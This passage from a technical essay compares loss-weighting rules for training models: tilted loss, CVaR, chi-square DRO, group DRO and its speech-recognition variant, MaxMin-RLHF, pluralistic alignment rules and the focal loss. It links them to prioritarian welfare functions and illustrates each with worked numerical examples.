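Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the total weight that the adversary puts on it. $Q$ is the set of reweightings the adversary can choose, $D$ measures how far a reweighting departs from equal shares, and $\nu$ is the penalty per unit of departure. Training minimises the model's loss under the adversary's best reweighting. In a variant called group DRO, the adversary can only move weight between labelled groups.

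A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i\log(Nq_i)$, which is zero when all shares are equal. Write the price as $\nu=1/t$. To find the adversary's best reply, differentiate the bracket with respect to each $q_i$, adding a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the shares summing to 1:

$$\ell_i-\frac1t\big(\log(Nq_i)+1\big)-\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}}.$$

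Each prompt's share is proportional to the exponential of $t$ times its loss. Putting these shares back into the bracket cancels the individual losses and leaves

$$L_t=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t\ell_i}\Big).$$

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies this quantity under the name "tilted loss". It approaches the mean loss as $t$ goes to zero and the largest loss as $t$ goes to infinity.

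For any fixed positive $t$, taking the logarithm and multiplying by $1/t$ preserve order, so minimising $L_t$ means minimising $\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}$. If the level $u_i$ is minus the loss, this is the same as maximising $\sum_i -e^{-tu_i}$, the Kolm-Pollak function from welfare economics with $\kappa=t$. A developer who worries about an unknown mix of prompts and a prioritarian who compares levels by their differences can therefore train on the same objective. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the same function to a burden, the distance residents travel to a service, where it runs from the average distance to the longest one as the aversion to inequality grows.

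The meaning of $t$ depends on the loss. If the loss is the failure rate $1-p$, the tilted loss is the Kolm-Pollak function of the success rate. If the loss is $-\log p$, then $e^{t\ell}=p^{-t}$, and minimising its sum is the same as using Atkinson's curve with $\varepsilon=1+t$, because $-\log p$ already gives weight $1/p$ before any tilt. Setting $t=1$ with a log loss therefore gives $\varepsilon=2$, which might surprise a developer who thinks of $t=1$ as moderate.

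Two other versions of DRO are widely used. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of prompts, such as the worst tenth. The adversary faces no penalty for reweighting prompts but can multiply a prompt's share by at most $1/\alpha$, so it gives the maximum weight to the prompts with the highest losses and zero to the rest.

The chi-square ball instead caps the total squared departure from equal shares:

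$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (Nq_i-1)^2\le\rho.$$

As long as every prompt has positive weight, the adversary's best response increases each prompt's weight linearly with its loss, and the objective equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the losses. For larger $\rho$, the easiest prompts get zero weight.

If four prompts have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, the exponentials at $t=1$ are 1.22, 1.49, 2.23 and 7.39. These sum to 12.33, so the last prompt gets 7.39/12.33, or about 0.60, of the weight.

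| Rule | Weight at 0.2 | Weight at 0.4 | Weight at 0.8 | Weight at 2.0 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, $t=1$ | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Chi-square ball, $\rho=0.25$ | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.20 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Largest loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The KL row has a lower objective than the chi-square row even though its weights are more extreme, because its objective subtracts a penalty of 0.29. Without the penalty, the average loss under its weights is 1.41.

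### Which rules are prioritarian

A prioritarian's weight for a prompt depends only on that prompt's own performance level. Atkinson's curves and the tilted loss with a fixed $t$ both meet this condition. The denominator of $q_i$ includes all the losses, but it is the same for every prompt and only changes the size of the step. The relative weight of prompts $i$ and $j$ is $e^{t(\ell_i-\ell_j)}$, regardless of the other prompts' losses.

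Conditional value at risk fails the condition because its weights depend on rank. Suppose the loss on the second prompt in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The worst half now consists of that prompt and the one at 2.0, so the prompt at 0.8 goes from half of the weight to none, although its own loss has not changed. Under the tilted loss with $t=1$, the prompt at 2.0 has 3.3 times the weight of the prompt at 0.8 both before and after the change. Mehta and colleagues work with a broader class, spectral risk measures, in which the developer fixes a list of weights in advance and assigns them in order, with the largest going to the highest loss. Welfare economists call the same construction the generalized Gini.

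With rank-based weights, a prompt whose success rate doesn't change can determine whether an update counts as an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three people, which also works for success rates in per cent. An update raises one prompt from 50 to 54, lowers another from 100 to 90 and leaves a third unchanged. The weights are 3 for the lowest, 2 for the middle and 1 for the highest. If the third prompt is at 70, the update raises the score from 390 to 392. If it is at 10, the update lowers the score from 230 to 228. Philosophers object that people far away in time or space shouldn't affect whether a benefit here outweighs the loss that comes with it. For a developer, the problem is that adding an unrelated batch of very hard problems to the training set can change how training trades off all the other prompts. With CVaR on the worst tenth, a batch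 that makes up a tenth of the data and that the model can't learn would receive all the weight.

The chi-square ball doesn't use ranks, but its weights depend on the mean and spread of all the losses, so it isn't prioritarian either. A KL ball, where the developer caps the divergence instead of penalizing it, also isn't prioritarian. To stay on the cap, $t$ has to change whenever the losses do, so progress on one prompt can alter the relative weight of two others.

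Separable weights are also easier to compute. A prompt's $e^{t\ell_i}$ or $p^{-\varepsilon}$ depends on that prompt alone, but whether it belongs to the worst tenth depends on the other prompts' losses. Mehta and colleagues show that weights estimated from a small batch can be badly wrong. In a batch of one, the only prompt is always the worst, so every DRO rule that normalises within the batch becomes the plain average. Their algorithm corrects this by keeping a running table of losses for the whole training set.

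Another option is to weight prompts by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, instead of by performance itself. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) takes the mean of regret raised to a power $\alpha$, where $\alpha=1$ gives the plain mean and higher values penalise unequal regret more. Suppose one prompt scores 0.10 and no training could raise it past 0.15, while another scores 0.50 and could reach 0.95. Their regrets are 0.05 and 0.45, so with $\alpha=2$ a small gain on the second prompt counts nine times as much, even though the model already handles it better. This measure is separable, but it favours the prompts with the most room to improve over those the model handles worst. It also requires an estimate of what is achievable on each prompt, which developers rarely have.

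### What each rule guarantees when the mix changes

Under the KL penalty, the adversary's best reply is at least as damaging as any other reweighting. It follows that for every mix $q$ of the training prompts,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i\;\le\;L_t+\frac1t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

Suppose the hardest of the four prompts makes up half of actual use and the other three split the rest equally. The KL divergence of this mix from equal shares is 0.14, so at $t=1$ the average loss can't exceed 1.13 + 0.14, or 1.27. The actual average is 1.23. The bound holds for any model, whether or not it was trained with weighting, and training on the tilted loss lowers the bound.

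CVaR on the worst half has a guarantee that is simpler to explain. The average loss is at most 1.40 on any mix in which no prompt becomes more than twice as common as in training. The mix above is just inside that limit. Its squared departure of 0.33 puts it outside the chi-square ball with $\rho=0.25$, so the bound of 1.20 in the table doesn't apply to it. The largest loss bounds the average on every possible mix, but at 2.00 it is a very loose bound for a likely one.

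For $\varepsilon$ above 1, Atkinson's curves give the same bound on the average of $-\log p$ as the tilted loss with $t=\varepsilon-1$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the objective is the mean of $-\log p$ over the training mix and involves no adversary. A user who counts right answers may care little about the average of $-\log p$, so a developer who wants a guarantee about the share of correct answers should tilt the failure rate $1-p$ instead.

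All of these guarantees cover only changes in the proportions of the prompts in the training set. They don't cover kinds of prompts missing from the set, because those have no $q_i$ for the adversary to raise. The bounds also apply to the prompts' true losses, so a guarantee computed from a few sampled responses is only as accurate as the estimates of those losses.

### Justifying a particular value

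A developer can work out what a value of $\varepsilon$ implies and judge whether that is acceptable, though no experiment can establish the right degree of moral priority. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) starts from two people with equal incomes and examines how much one may lose for the other to gain. The same test can be applied to two prompts that both score 0.5. If one rises to 1.0, the other may fall to 0 at $\varepsilon=0$, 0.17 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 0.25 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.33 at $\varepsilon=2$. Maximin allows no fall.

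Surveys offer another check. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people in the UK how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale of 0 to 10. If going from 2 to 3 was worth 100, the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. Atkinson's formula fits the answers best at $\varepsilon=0.48$, close to the square root. The estimate depends on whether respondents found the question clear. Those who did gave values between 0.6 and 0.7, while the roughly one-fifth who said it made no sense to them showed no aversion to inequality. Studies of income that ask people to choose between whole societies find values from 1 to over 3.

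Even a firm figure would not transfer to prompts, because the respondents were thinking about how people's lives go. Suppose the people who send hard prompts average 5 out of 10 for life satisfaction, and everyone else averages 7.5. At $\varepsilon=0.48$, a benefit to the first group counts about 1.2 times as much as the same benefit to the second. If we replace the life satisfaction scores with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a ratio of 2.9.

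The insurance argument gives firmer guidance, because a weight can represent how common a prompt might become. A developer who believes that no kind of prompt will become more than five times as common as in training can set the CVaR fraction to one fifth. A developer who can estimate how far the mix of prompts may drift in KL divergence can instead choose the $t$ that minimizes the bound on the average loss. For the example's drift of 0.14, that $t$ is about 0.7 and the bound is 1.24. $\varepsilon=2$ looks extreme when weights are read as frequencies, because it treats a prompt at 0.1 as if it might turn out 81 times as common as one at 0.9.

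The developer can check usage logs from earlier models to see how much the mix of prompts has shifted. If the purpose is faster learning, the developer can tune the steepness like any other training setting.

With the tilted loss, the developer also has to fit $t$ to the spread of the losses. A gap of $d$ between two losses produces a weight ratio of $e^{td}$, so a target ratio $r$ requires $t=\log r/d$. To give a prompt with a loss of 2.0 three times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2, $t$ should be 0.61. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024), a study of walking distances to supermarkets, similarly rescales its aversion parameter to the data. As the losses shrink during training, the weights drift back towards equality if $t$ is fixed. Rescaling $t$ at every step would prevent this, but each prompt's relative weight would then depend on the spread of all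 the losses, so the rule would no longer be prioritarian. Setting $t$ once from the starting model avoids that dependence during training.

Steep weights also add statistical noise, which in practice limits how high all these parameters can be set. If a prompt has a true success rate of 0.25, eight sampled responses will contain exactly one success about 27% of the time. The estimate is then 0.125, which doubles the prompt's weight at $\varepsilon=1$ and quadruples it at $\varepsilon=2$. Concentrating weight on a few prompts makes the update noisier too. A common measure of how many prompts effectively contribute is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the four-prompt example, it falls from 4 under the plain average to 2.4 at $t=1$, and to almost exactly 1 at $t=5$, where the hardest prompt has 99.7% of the weight. Li and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved losses, the sharpest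 curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to $t$ when $t$ is large, so training must take smaller steps.

For success rates on prompts of roughly equal importance, these considerations favour a modest setting, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 or an exponential with a similar range of weights. A developer who wants steeper weighting should be able to name the people, or the plausible change in use, that would justify a ratio of 81 to 1.

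## Weighting groups of users, languages or domains

A developer can weight groups of prompts instead of single prompts. A group is a set of prompts or users that share a label, such as a language, a country or a subject. Success rates are easier to measure for groups. With eight responses to one prompt, an estimated success rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.16, but with eight responses to each of 200 such prompts in one language, the standard error falls to about 0.01. A few wrong reference answers also do less damage when weights are based on group averages than when each prompt has its own weight.

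The moral case for priority is about people, so it applies more directly to groups such as the speakers of a language than to groups such as chemistry prompts. The reason to favour chemistry prompts would usually be to guard against a change in how the model is used. In either case, the developer needs labels, and someone has to decide which groups to label.

### Group DRO

Group DRO trains against the group with the highest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it a practical algorithm. With $L_g$ as the average loss on group $g$, the objective is

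$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms are equal because an adversary who can divide the weights $q_g$ freely puts everything on the worst group. Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm moves the weight gradually. All groups start with equal weight, and training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw examples and compute each group's loss.
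2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model, multiplying each group's gradient by its new weight.

Suppose three languages have losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5, and $\eta=0.5$. The multipliers are 1.22, 1.42 and 2.12, so the weights go from a third each to 0.26, 0.30 and 0.44. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the third language would have 98% of the weight. The multipliers compound, so a group's weight depends on its total loss over all rounds, but under the tilted loss with a fixed $t$, constant losses give constant weights. Group DRO keeps moving towards maximin until the worst group improves enough that another group has the highest loss.

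Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, using BERT, a small language model. The task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words and then fail on pairs that contain them but aren't contradictions. The researchers formed six groups from the right answer and the presence of such a word. After three passes through the data, accuracy on the worst group was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively. After 20 passes, both models fitted the training data almost perfectly, and the gain on the worst group shrank to 0.7 points.

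They also tried a simpler rule that draws every group equally often. On MultiNLI, its accuracy on the worst group was 64.8%, below the 66.4% of a similarly tuned unweighted model. A rare group isn't always a hard one, so a rule based on size can give extra weight to groups the model already handles well.

### Languages whose losses are not comparable

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse performance. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that this assumption fails badly in speech recognition when the groups are languages. They fine-tuned two speech models on sets of six languages, in 14 settings in total. Compared with unweighted training, group DRO increased the error rate on the worst language in 7 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

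The loss in this study grows with the length of a recording and varies with the sounds of a language. Spanish had many long recordings, so its loss was high and it received more weight, even though the models already recognised it better than most of the other languages. A language with a high loss that can't fall much further can end up with nearly all the weight.

Their fix is to compute each language's loss over roughly equal amounts of audio and to divide the loss in the weight update by $q_g+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The division makes a language that already has a lot of weight gain more slowly. For fixed losses, the weights settle where $q_g+\alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$, as long as every weight is positive. With $\alpha=0.1$, the three languages in the example would get weights of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, whereas group DRO would eventually give all the weight to the third.

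In one setting, the worst language was Cantonese, with a character error rate of 66.9% without weighting, 105.4% with group DRO and 48.1% with the modified method. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.) The average error rates were 19.5%, 38.8% and 16.4%, respectively. The modified method had the lowest worst-language error in every setting and the lowest average in 13 of the 14, so here the improvement usually didn't make results worse for the other languages.

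Text models have a similar problem, because languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same content. Weighting groups by their success rates on translations of the same tasks would be safer than weighting them by raw losses.

### Worst group, weighted sum or gap penalty

Developers who want fairness between groups have two common alternatives to the worst-group loss. One is a weighted sum of group success rates, with weights that are either fixed or given by the slope of a transform $h$ at each group's own success rate. The other is the average minus a penalty on the gap between the best and worst groups:

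$$\sum_g s_gP_g-\lambda\,(P_{\max}-P_{\min}).$$

Here $P_g$ is the success rate of group $g$, $s_g$ is its share of the prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With two groups, the better one has an effective weight of $s_g-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than that group's share, the weight is negative, and training rewards the model for getting worse at that group's prompts.

Take two groups of equal size and set $\lambda=1$. In the weighted sum, group B counts twice as much as group A.

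| Model | Group A | Group B | Worst group | Weighted sum | Average minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Levelled down | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Better for B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The levelled-down model ranks first under the gap penalty, although group A has lost 0.30 and group B has gained nothing. It even ranks above the third model, which is better for both groups. The first two models tie under the worst-group loss, while the weighted sum penalizes group A's fall. The worst-group loss also doesn't depend on group size, so it would improve if 1% of users gained 0.01 and the other 99% lost 0.10, as long as the 1% were still the worst off. With a weighted sum, the developer can account for group size by multiplying each group's weight by the number of people in it.

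Levelling down also happens in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) showed this in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* with two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran example code from the toolkits' guides with small changes. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the worse-performing group improved and partly because the better-performing one got worse.

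They explain the cause with a hypothetical cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first flag more uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying uncertain white patients as low risk. This second step helps no Black patients and leaves more white patients with undetected cancer. Software that maximises accuracy subject to equal detection rates will often do this because reclassifying uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least. Reports that give only the gap in detection rates don't show this harm.

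Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a minimum rate for every group instead. In the table, a minimum of 0.65 would rule out both the current model and the levelled-down one. This approach is close to sufficientarianism, and the developer still has to justify the choice of minimum.

Measures of equality can mislead for language models too. *APPA* (2026) compares ways of combining rewards from different groups, including survey respondents from different countries. Training on the lowest group reward gave high scores on a fairness index, but it left both the worst-off group and the average group less well aligned than an adaptive rule did.

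### Groups that want different answers

With preference data, groups may disagree about which response to the same prompt is better. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to this case by minimising the largest DPO loss of any group. The method draws a group in proportion to its share of the data and multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell N/N_g}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example drawn, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_g$ is the size of the group. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for drawing small groups less often and also scales the model update.

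They tested a variant with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 examples. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another option picked at random. Compared with unweighted training, the method lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy. Most of the extra weight went to the two groups on which the model had done worst before this stage.

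In simulations with equally large groups, weighting by inverse group size had no effect, while the robust method still helped the harder group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the robust method offers little when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. They describe a version that trades off worst-group performance against average performance.

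The prompts in this method name the group, so the model can give Japanese and Nigerian respondents different answers. The groups still compete for the model's capacity, but the conflict is sharper when the model can't infer the group from the prompt and has to give every group the same answer.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study this harder case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route through a separate reward model. Suppose 80% of people always prefer response A and 20% always prefer B. A single reward model learns only that A wins 80% of the time, just as it would if everyone leaned towards A and sometimes chose B. The language model then learns to give A to everyone. Their impossibility result, for rewards linear in fixed features, puts a lower bound on what group $u$ loses compared with a model trained for that group alone:

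$$\text{loss}_u\ge C\,\varepsilon_u\,(1-s_u).$$

$C$ is a positive constant that depends on the training setup, $\varepsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and $s_u$ is its share of the population. For equally distinctive groups, the bound is four times as high for a group of 20% as for one of 80%. More data of the same kind can't remove this loss, because the reward model has averaged the groups' conflicting preferences.

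MaxMin-RLHF fits one reward model per group. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the language model on that group's rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different preferences, and measured win rates against the starting model.

| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
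|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the single reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss. The larger group seems to have lost almost nothing under MaxMin-RLHF. Across three pairs of groups and four ratios, the larger group did better with a single reward model in only three of twelve comparisons, by about one point at most. But the test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. MaxMin-RLHF learned from evenly split users, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. Compared with that row, the smaller group gained 8 points here and 2 to 3 points in the other two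 pairs.

The advantage is less reliable when the minority is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an earlier test of the method on film reviews and found that it served the minority poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's examples, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. A model for a group with 1% of the data therefore has about ten times the error of one trained on the whole dataset.

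Their alternative learns a shared set of features from the full dataset and uses each group's data only to learn how to combine them for that group. They tested it on school mathematics problems, with a simulated minority that preferred step-by-step teaching. When the minority made up 5% of the data, its average score was 0.288 with shared features and 0.137 with MaxMin-RLHF. At 15%, MaxMin-RLHF did better, scoring 0.317 against 0.277 for shared features. Sharing features helps most when a group has too little data to support its own reward model.

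MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare rewards across groups, but rewards learned from pairwise preferences aren't directly comparable. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's reward model leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop that group from counting as the worst off. The developer needs a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the starting model, and a reason to treat a unit of reward as equal across groups.

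The worst-group rule is one way to settle a conflict. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward function for each party and then chooses a single policy by one of three rules. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the parties' rewards, the Nash rule maximises their product, and the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest reward. For equally weighted parties with positive rewards, these rules correspond to Atkinson's $\varepsilon=0$, $\varepsilon=1$ and the limit of large $\varepsilon$, respectively. The Nash rule corresponds to $\varepsilon=1$ because maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

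In their example, two equally large parties rank three options in opposite orders. The table adds a fourth option, D, to separate the rules.

| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

Without D, the options all have the same sum, while the Nash and egalitarian rules favor the compromise, B. With D, the utilitarian and Nash rules both favor D. The egalitarian rule still favors B, although D would give the first party 0.4 more and the second only 0.1 less. If the parties care about expected rewards, choosing A half the time and C the other half is as good as B under all three rules. This is the ex ante view of risk again, and one party gets nothing each time.

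Zhong and colleagues prove how close the chosen policy comes to the best one when rewards are estimated from limited data. Their guarantees assume that the parties are known and answer honestly. They note that later work shows people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under such rules. Misreporting is a particular worry under the egalitarian rule, because a group can benefit from appearing badly off.

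If the model may know the user's group, much of the conflict between groups disappears. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that takes the group as an input, using a single comparison from each user. In tests with human coffee ratings and synthetic ratings from language models, every group did better on the paper's measure, which compares the best achievable welfare with the welfare under the policy. For disagreements about taste or style, answering groups differently seems better than making the majority accept a compromise, but it doesn't settle disputes over answers that affect other people.

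### Missing labels, wrong labels and people hidden inside groups

Many datasets have no group labels, so Chakraborty and colleagues recover groups by clustering the annotators. They start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, refit each model on its own annotators, and repeat. In a test with simulated users, the procedure placed everyone correctly after four rounds. Real users are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the developer has to choose the number of clusters in advance. The clusters also group people by what they want rather than by how well the model serves them.

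Conditional value at risk protects groups without identifying them. The average loss over the worst tenth of prompts is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that sends at least a tenth of the prompts, however the group is defined. This bound is pessimistic, because the worst tenth may be a mixture of unrelated hard and faulty prompts that no real group sends. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead groups prompts by measured difficulty, but these groups needn't correspond to groups of people.

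Imperfect labels can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Without weighting, its accuracy on the worst group was 37.8%. Group DRO with correct gender labels raised this to 86.7%. When they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, creating 64 groups, accuracy on the worst group was still 78.9%. Wearing lipstick was closely related to gender, and a weaker proxy would help less.

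Random errors in group labels make the groups look more alike. Suppose two equally large groups have success rates of 0.90 and 0.60, and a fifth of the labels in each are wrong. The measured rates are 0.84 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. Weights based on these rates will be too even, and a fifth of the weight meant for the worse group will go to prompts from the better one.

A group's average can also hide a badly served subgroup, even when the labels are accurate. Suppose 80% of a language's prompts use its standard form, with a success rate of 0.80, and 20% use a dialect, with a rate of 0.30. The average is 0.70. If a second language has a rate of 0.65 throughout, group DRO will put its weight on that language, even though the dialect speakers are much worse off. Raising the first language's weight might not help them either, since training could improve the standard form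 instead. The survey test by Ramesh and colleagues has the same problem, because it took each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and so left out people who gave a different answer.

Smaller groups reveal more of these differences. Groups can also overlap, so that a prompt counts towards both its language and its dialect. Brodkey and colleagues give guarantees for overlapping groups. The data required for these guarantees grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so halving that share doubles the data required.

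Small groups also bring back the noise that grouping was meant to reduce. If 50 groups all have a true success rate of 0.70 and the developer measures each with 100 responses, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.60. A worst-group rule would give extra weight to that group even though it scored low by chance. Before splitting a group, a developer should check that the difference between its parts appears again in a fresh sample.

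## Weighting examples in supervised and preference fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning weights some tokens much more heavily than others, even if the developer adds no weights for prompts or groups. This weighting comes from the shape of the standard loss.

### Cross-entropy as a priority weight

The standard loss, called cross-entropy, is the sum of $-\log p_t$ over the target tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to each one. The slope of $\log p_t$ is $1/p_t$, so cross-entropy amounts to Atkinson's curve with $\varepsilon=1$, applied to tokens. *Beyond Log Likelihood* places cross-entropy in a family of losses,

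$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which give a small gain the weight $p^{\alpha-1}$, so $\varepsilon=1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss becomes cross-entropy. At $\alpha=1$, training maximises the plain average of the token probabilities. Above 1, gains count for more on tokens that the model already predicts well.

A developer who adds weights has to allow for the extra weight that cross-entropy already gives to low-probability targets. Suppose each prompt had exactly one acceptable response, so that the success rate $p$ equalled the probability of the target text. Multiplying the cross-entropy by $p^{1-\varepsilon}$ would then reproduce Atkinson's curve. The multiplier would be $p$ for the plain average, $\sqrt p$ for the square root, and 1 for the logarithm. Multiplying by $1/p$, which is the logarithm's weight in reinforcement learning, would give $\varepsilon=2$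 here.

Most prompts have many acceptable responses, so an improbable token doesn't mean the model handles the prompt badly. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly 95% of the time, but the reference answer opens with a word to which the model assigns a probability of 0.02. Cross-entropy weights a small increase in that word's probability about 50 times as heavily as an equal increase for a token that is already almost certain, although the model would only be learning a different phrasing.

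A model can also assign high probability to the tokens of a correct solution and still be poor at solving such problems itself. In a worked solution to a hard mathematics problem, most tokens are easy to predict from the steps before them, because they copy numbers or continue standard phrases. *Beyond Log Likelihood* reports that before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave the target tokens of a mathematics training set an average probability of 0.76, but averaged only 0.9% on five mathematics benchmarks.

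Prompt weights therefore have to come from sampling responses and checking them. The developer can estimate each prompt's success rate before training and multiply the loss on all its target tokens by a weight that depends modestly on that estimate. This only approximates maximising $h(p)$, because training raises the probability of only one reference response, not every correct one. The estimates also go out of date as the model learns.

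### The focal loss

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced the focal loss in 2017 for object detection, the task of locating and labelling the objects in an image. Their detector scored tens of thousands of candidate regions per image, nearly all of them background. Each easy background region added very little loss, but together they swamped the few regions that contained objects. The focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

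$$\ell_{\text{focal}}(p)=-(1-p)^\gamma\log p.$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. Differentiating with the product rule gives the priority weight:

$$-\ell_{\text{focal}}'(p)=\frac{(1-p)^\gamma}{p}+\gamma(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log\frac1p.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy weight times the shrinking factor. The second term arises because raising $p$ also reduces the factor itself.

| Loss | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9 | Ratio of 0.1 to 0.9 |
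|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, $-p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 9 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 12.2 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 380 |

An Atkinson curve would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.7 to produce a ratio of 380. But nearly all of the focal loss's extra steepness comes from the low weight it gives to tokens that the model predicts well. Among improbable tokens, it is slightly flatter than cross-entropy. A token with probability 0.01 gets about 8.7 times the weight of one with probability 0.1, compared with 10 times under cross-entropy.

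The focal loss suits object detection because a region usually has one right label, so a low probability on that label means the model is wrong. In text, a target token with a probability of 0.02 may be one of many reasonable choices. The focal loss would then concentrate training on places where the reference's wording is arbitrary.

### Evidence for weighting hard examples

In *Take the Bull by the Horns*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) weighted whole examples by their loss. Their method, instance-reweighted DRO, uses the KL-penalised adversary, so each example in a batch gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/r}$, with $r=10$. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on two instruction datasets. Compared with equal weights, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 63.20 to 63.29 with Alpaca and from 63.22 to 63.36 with Open-Platypus, gains so small that they could be due to chance.

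The choice of $r$ may explain why so little changed. Among the web texts that Chen and colleagues list, the highest loss is 1.13 and a middling one is 0.54. At $r=10$, the first text would get only 6% more weight than the second. If the code instead sums the loss over tokens, as the paper's formula does, the weight depends heavily on length. Two responses of 300 and 600 tokens with the same average loss of 0.5 have summed losses of 150 and 300, so the longer one would get about three million times the weight. A developer who uses this rule should average the loss within each response and then choose $r$ to fit the spread of those averages.

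Stronger selection, training only on the highest-loss quarter of each batch, gave averages of 62.83 and 61.15, below those from equal weights on both datasets. Training only on the lowest-loss quarter was slightly worse still, which suggests that discarding three-quarters of the data was part of the problem. Chen and colleagues also took a model already tuned on Open-Platypus and trained it on 100 more batches. Its average rose from 63.22 to 63.68 with the exponential weights and to 63.57 with the lowest-loss quarter, but fell to 62.92 with the highest-loss quarter.

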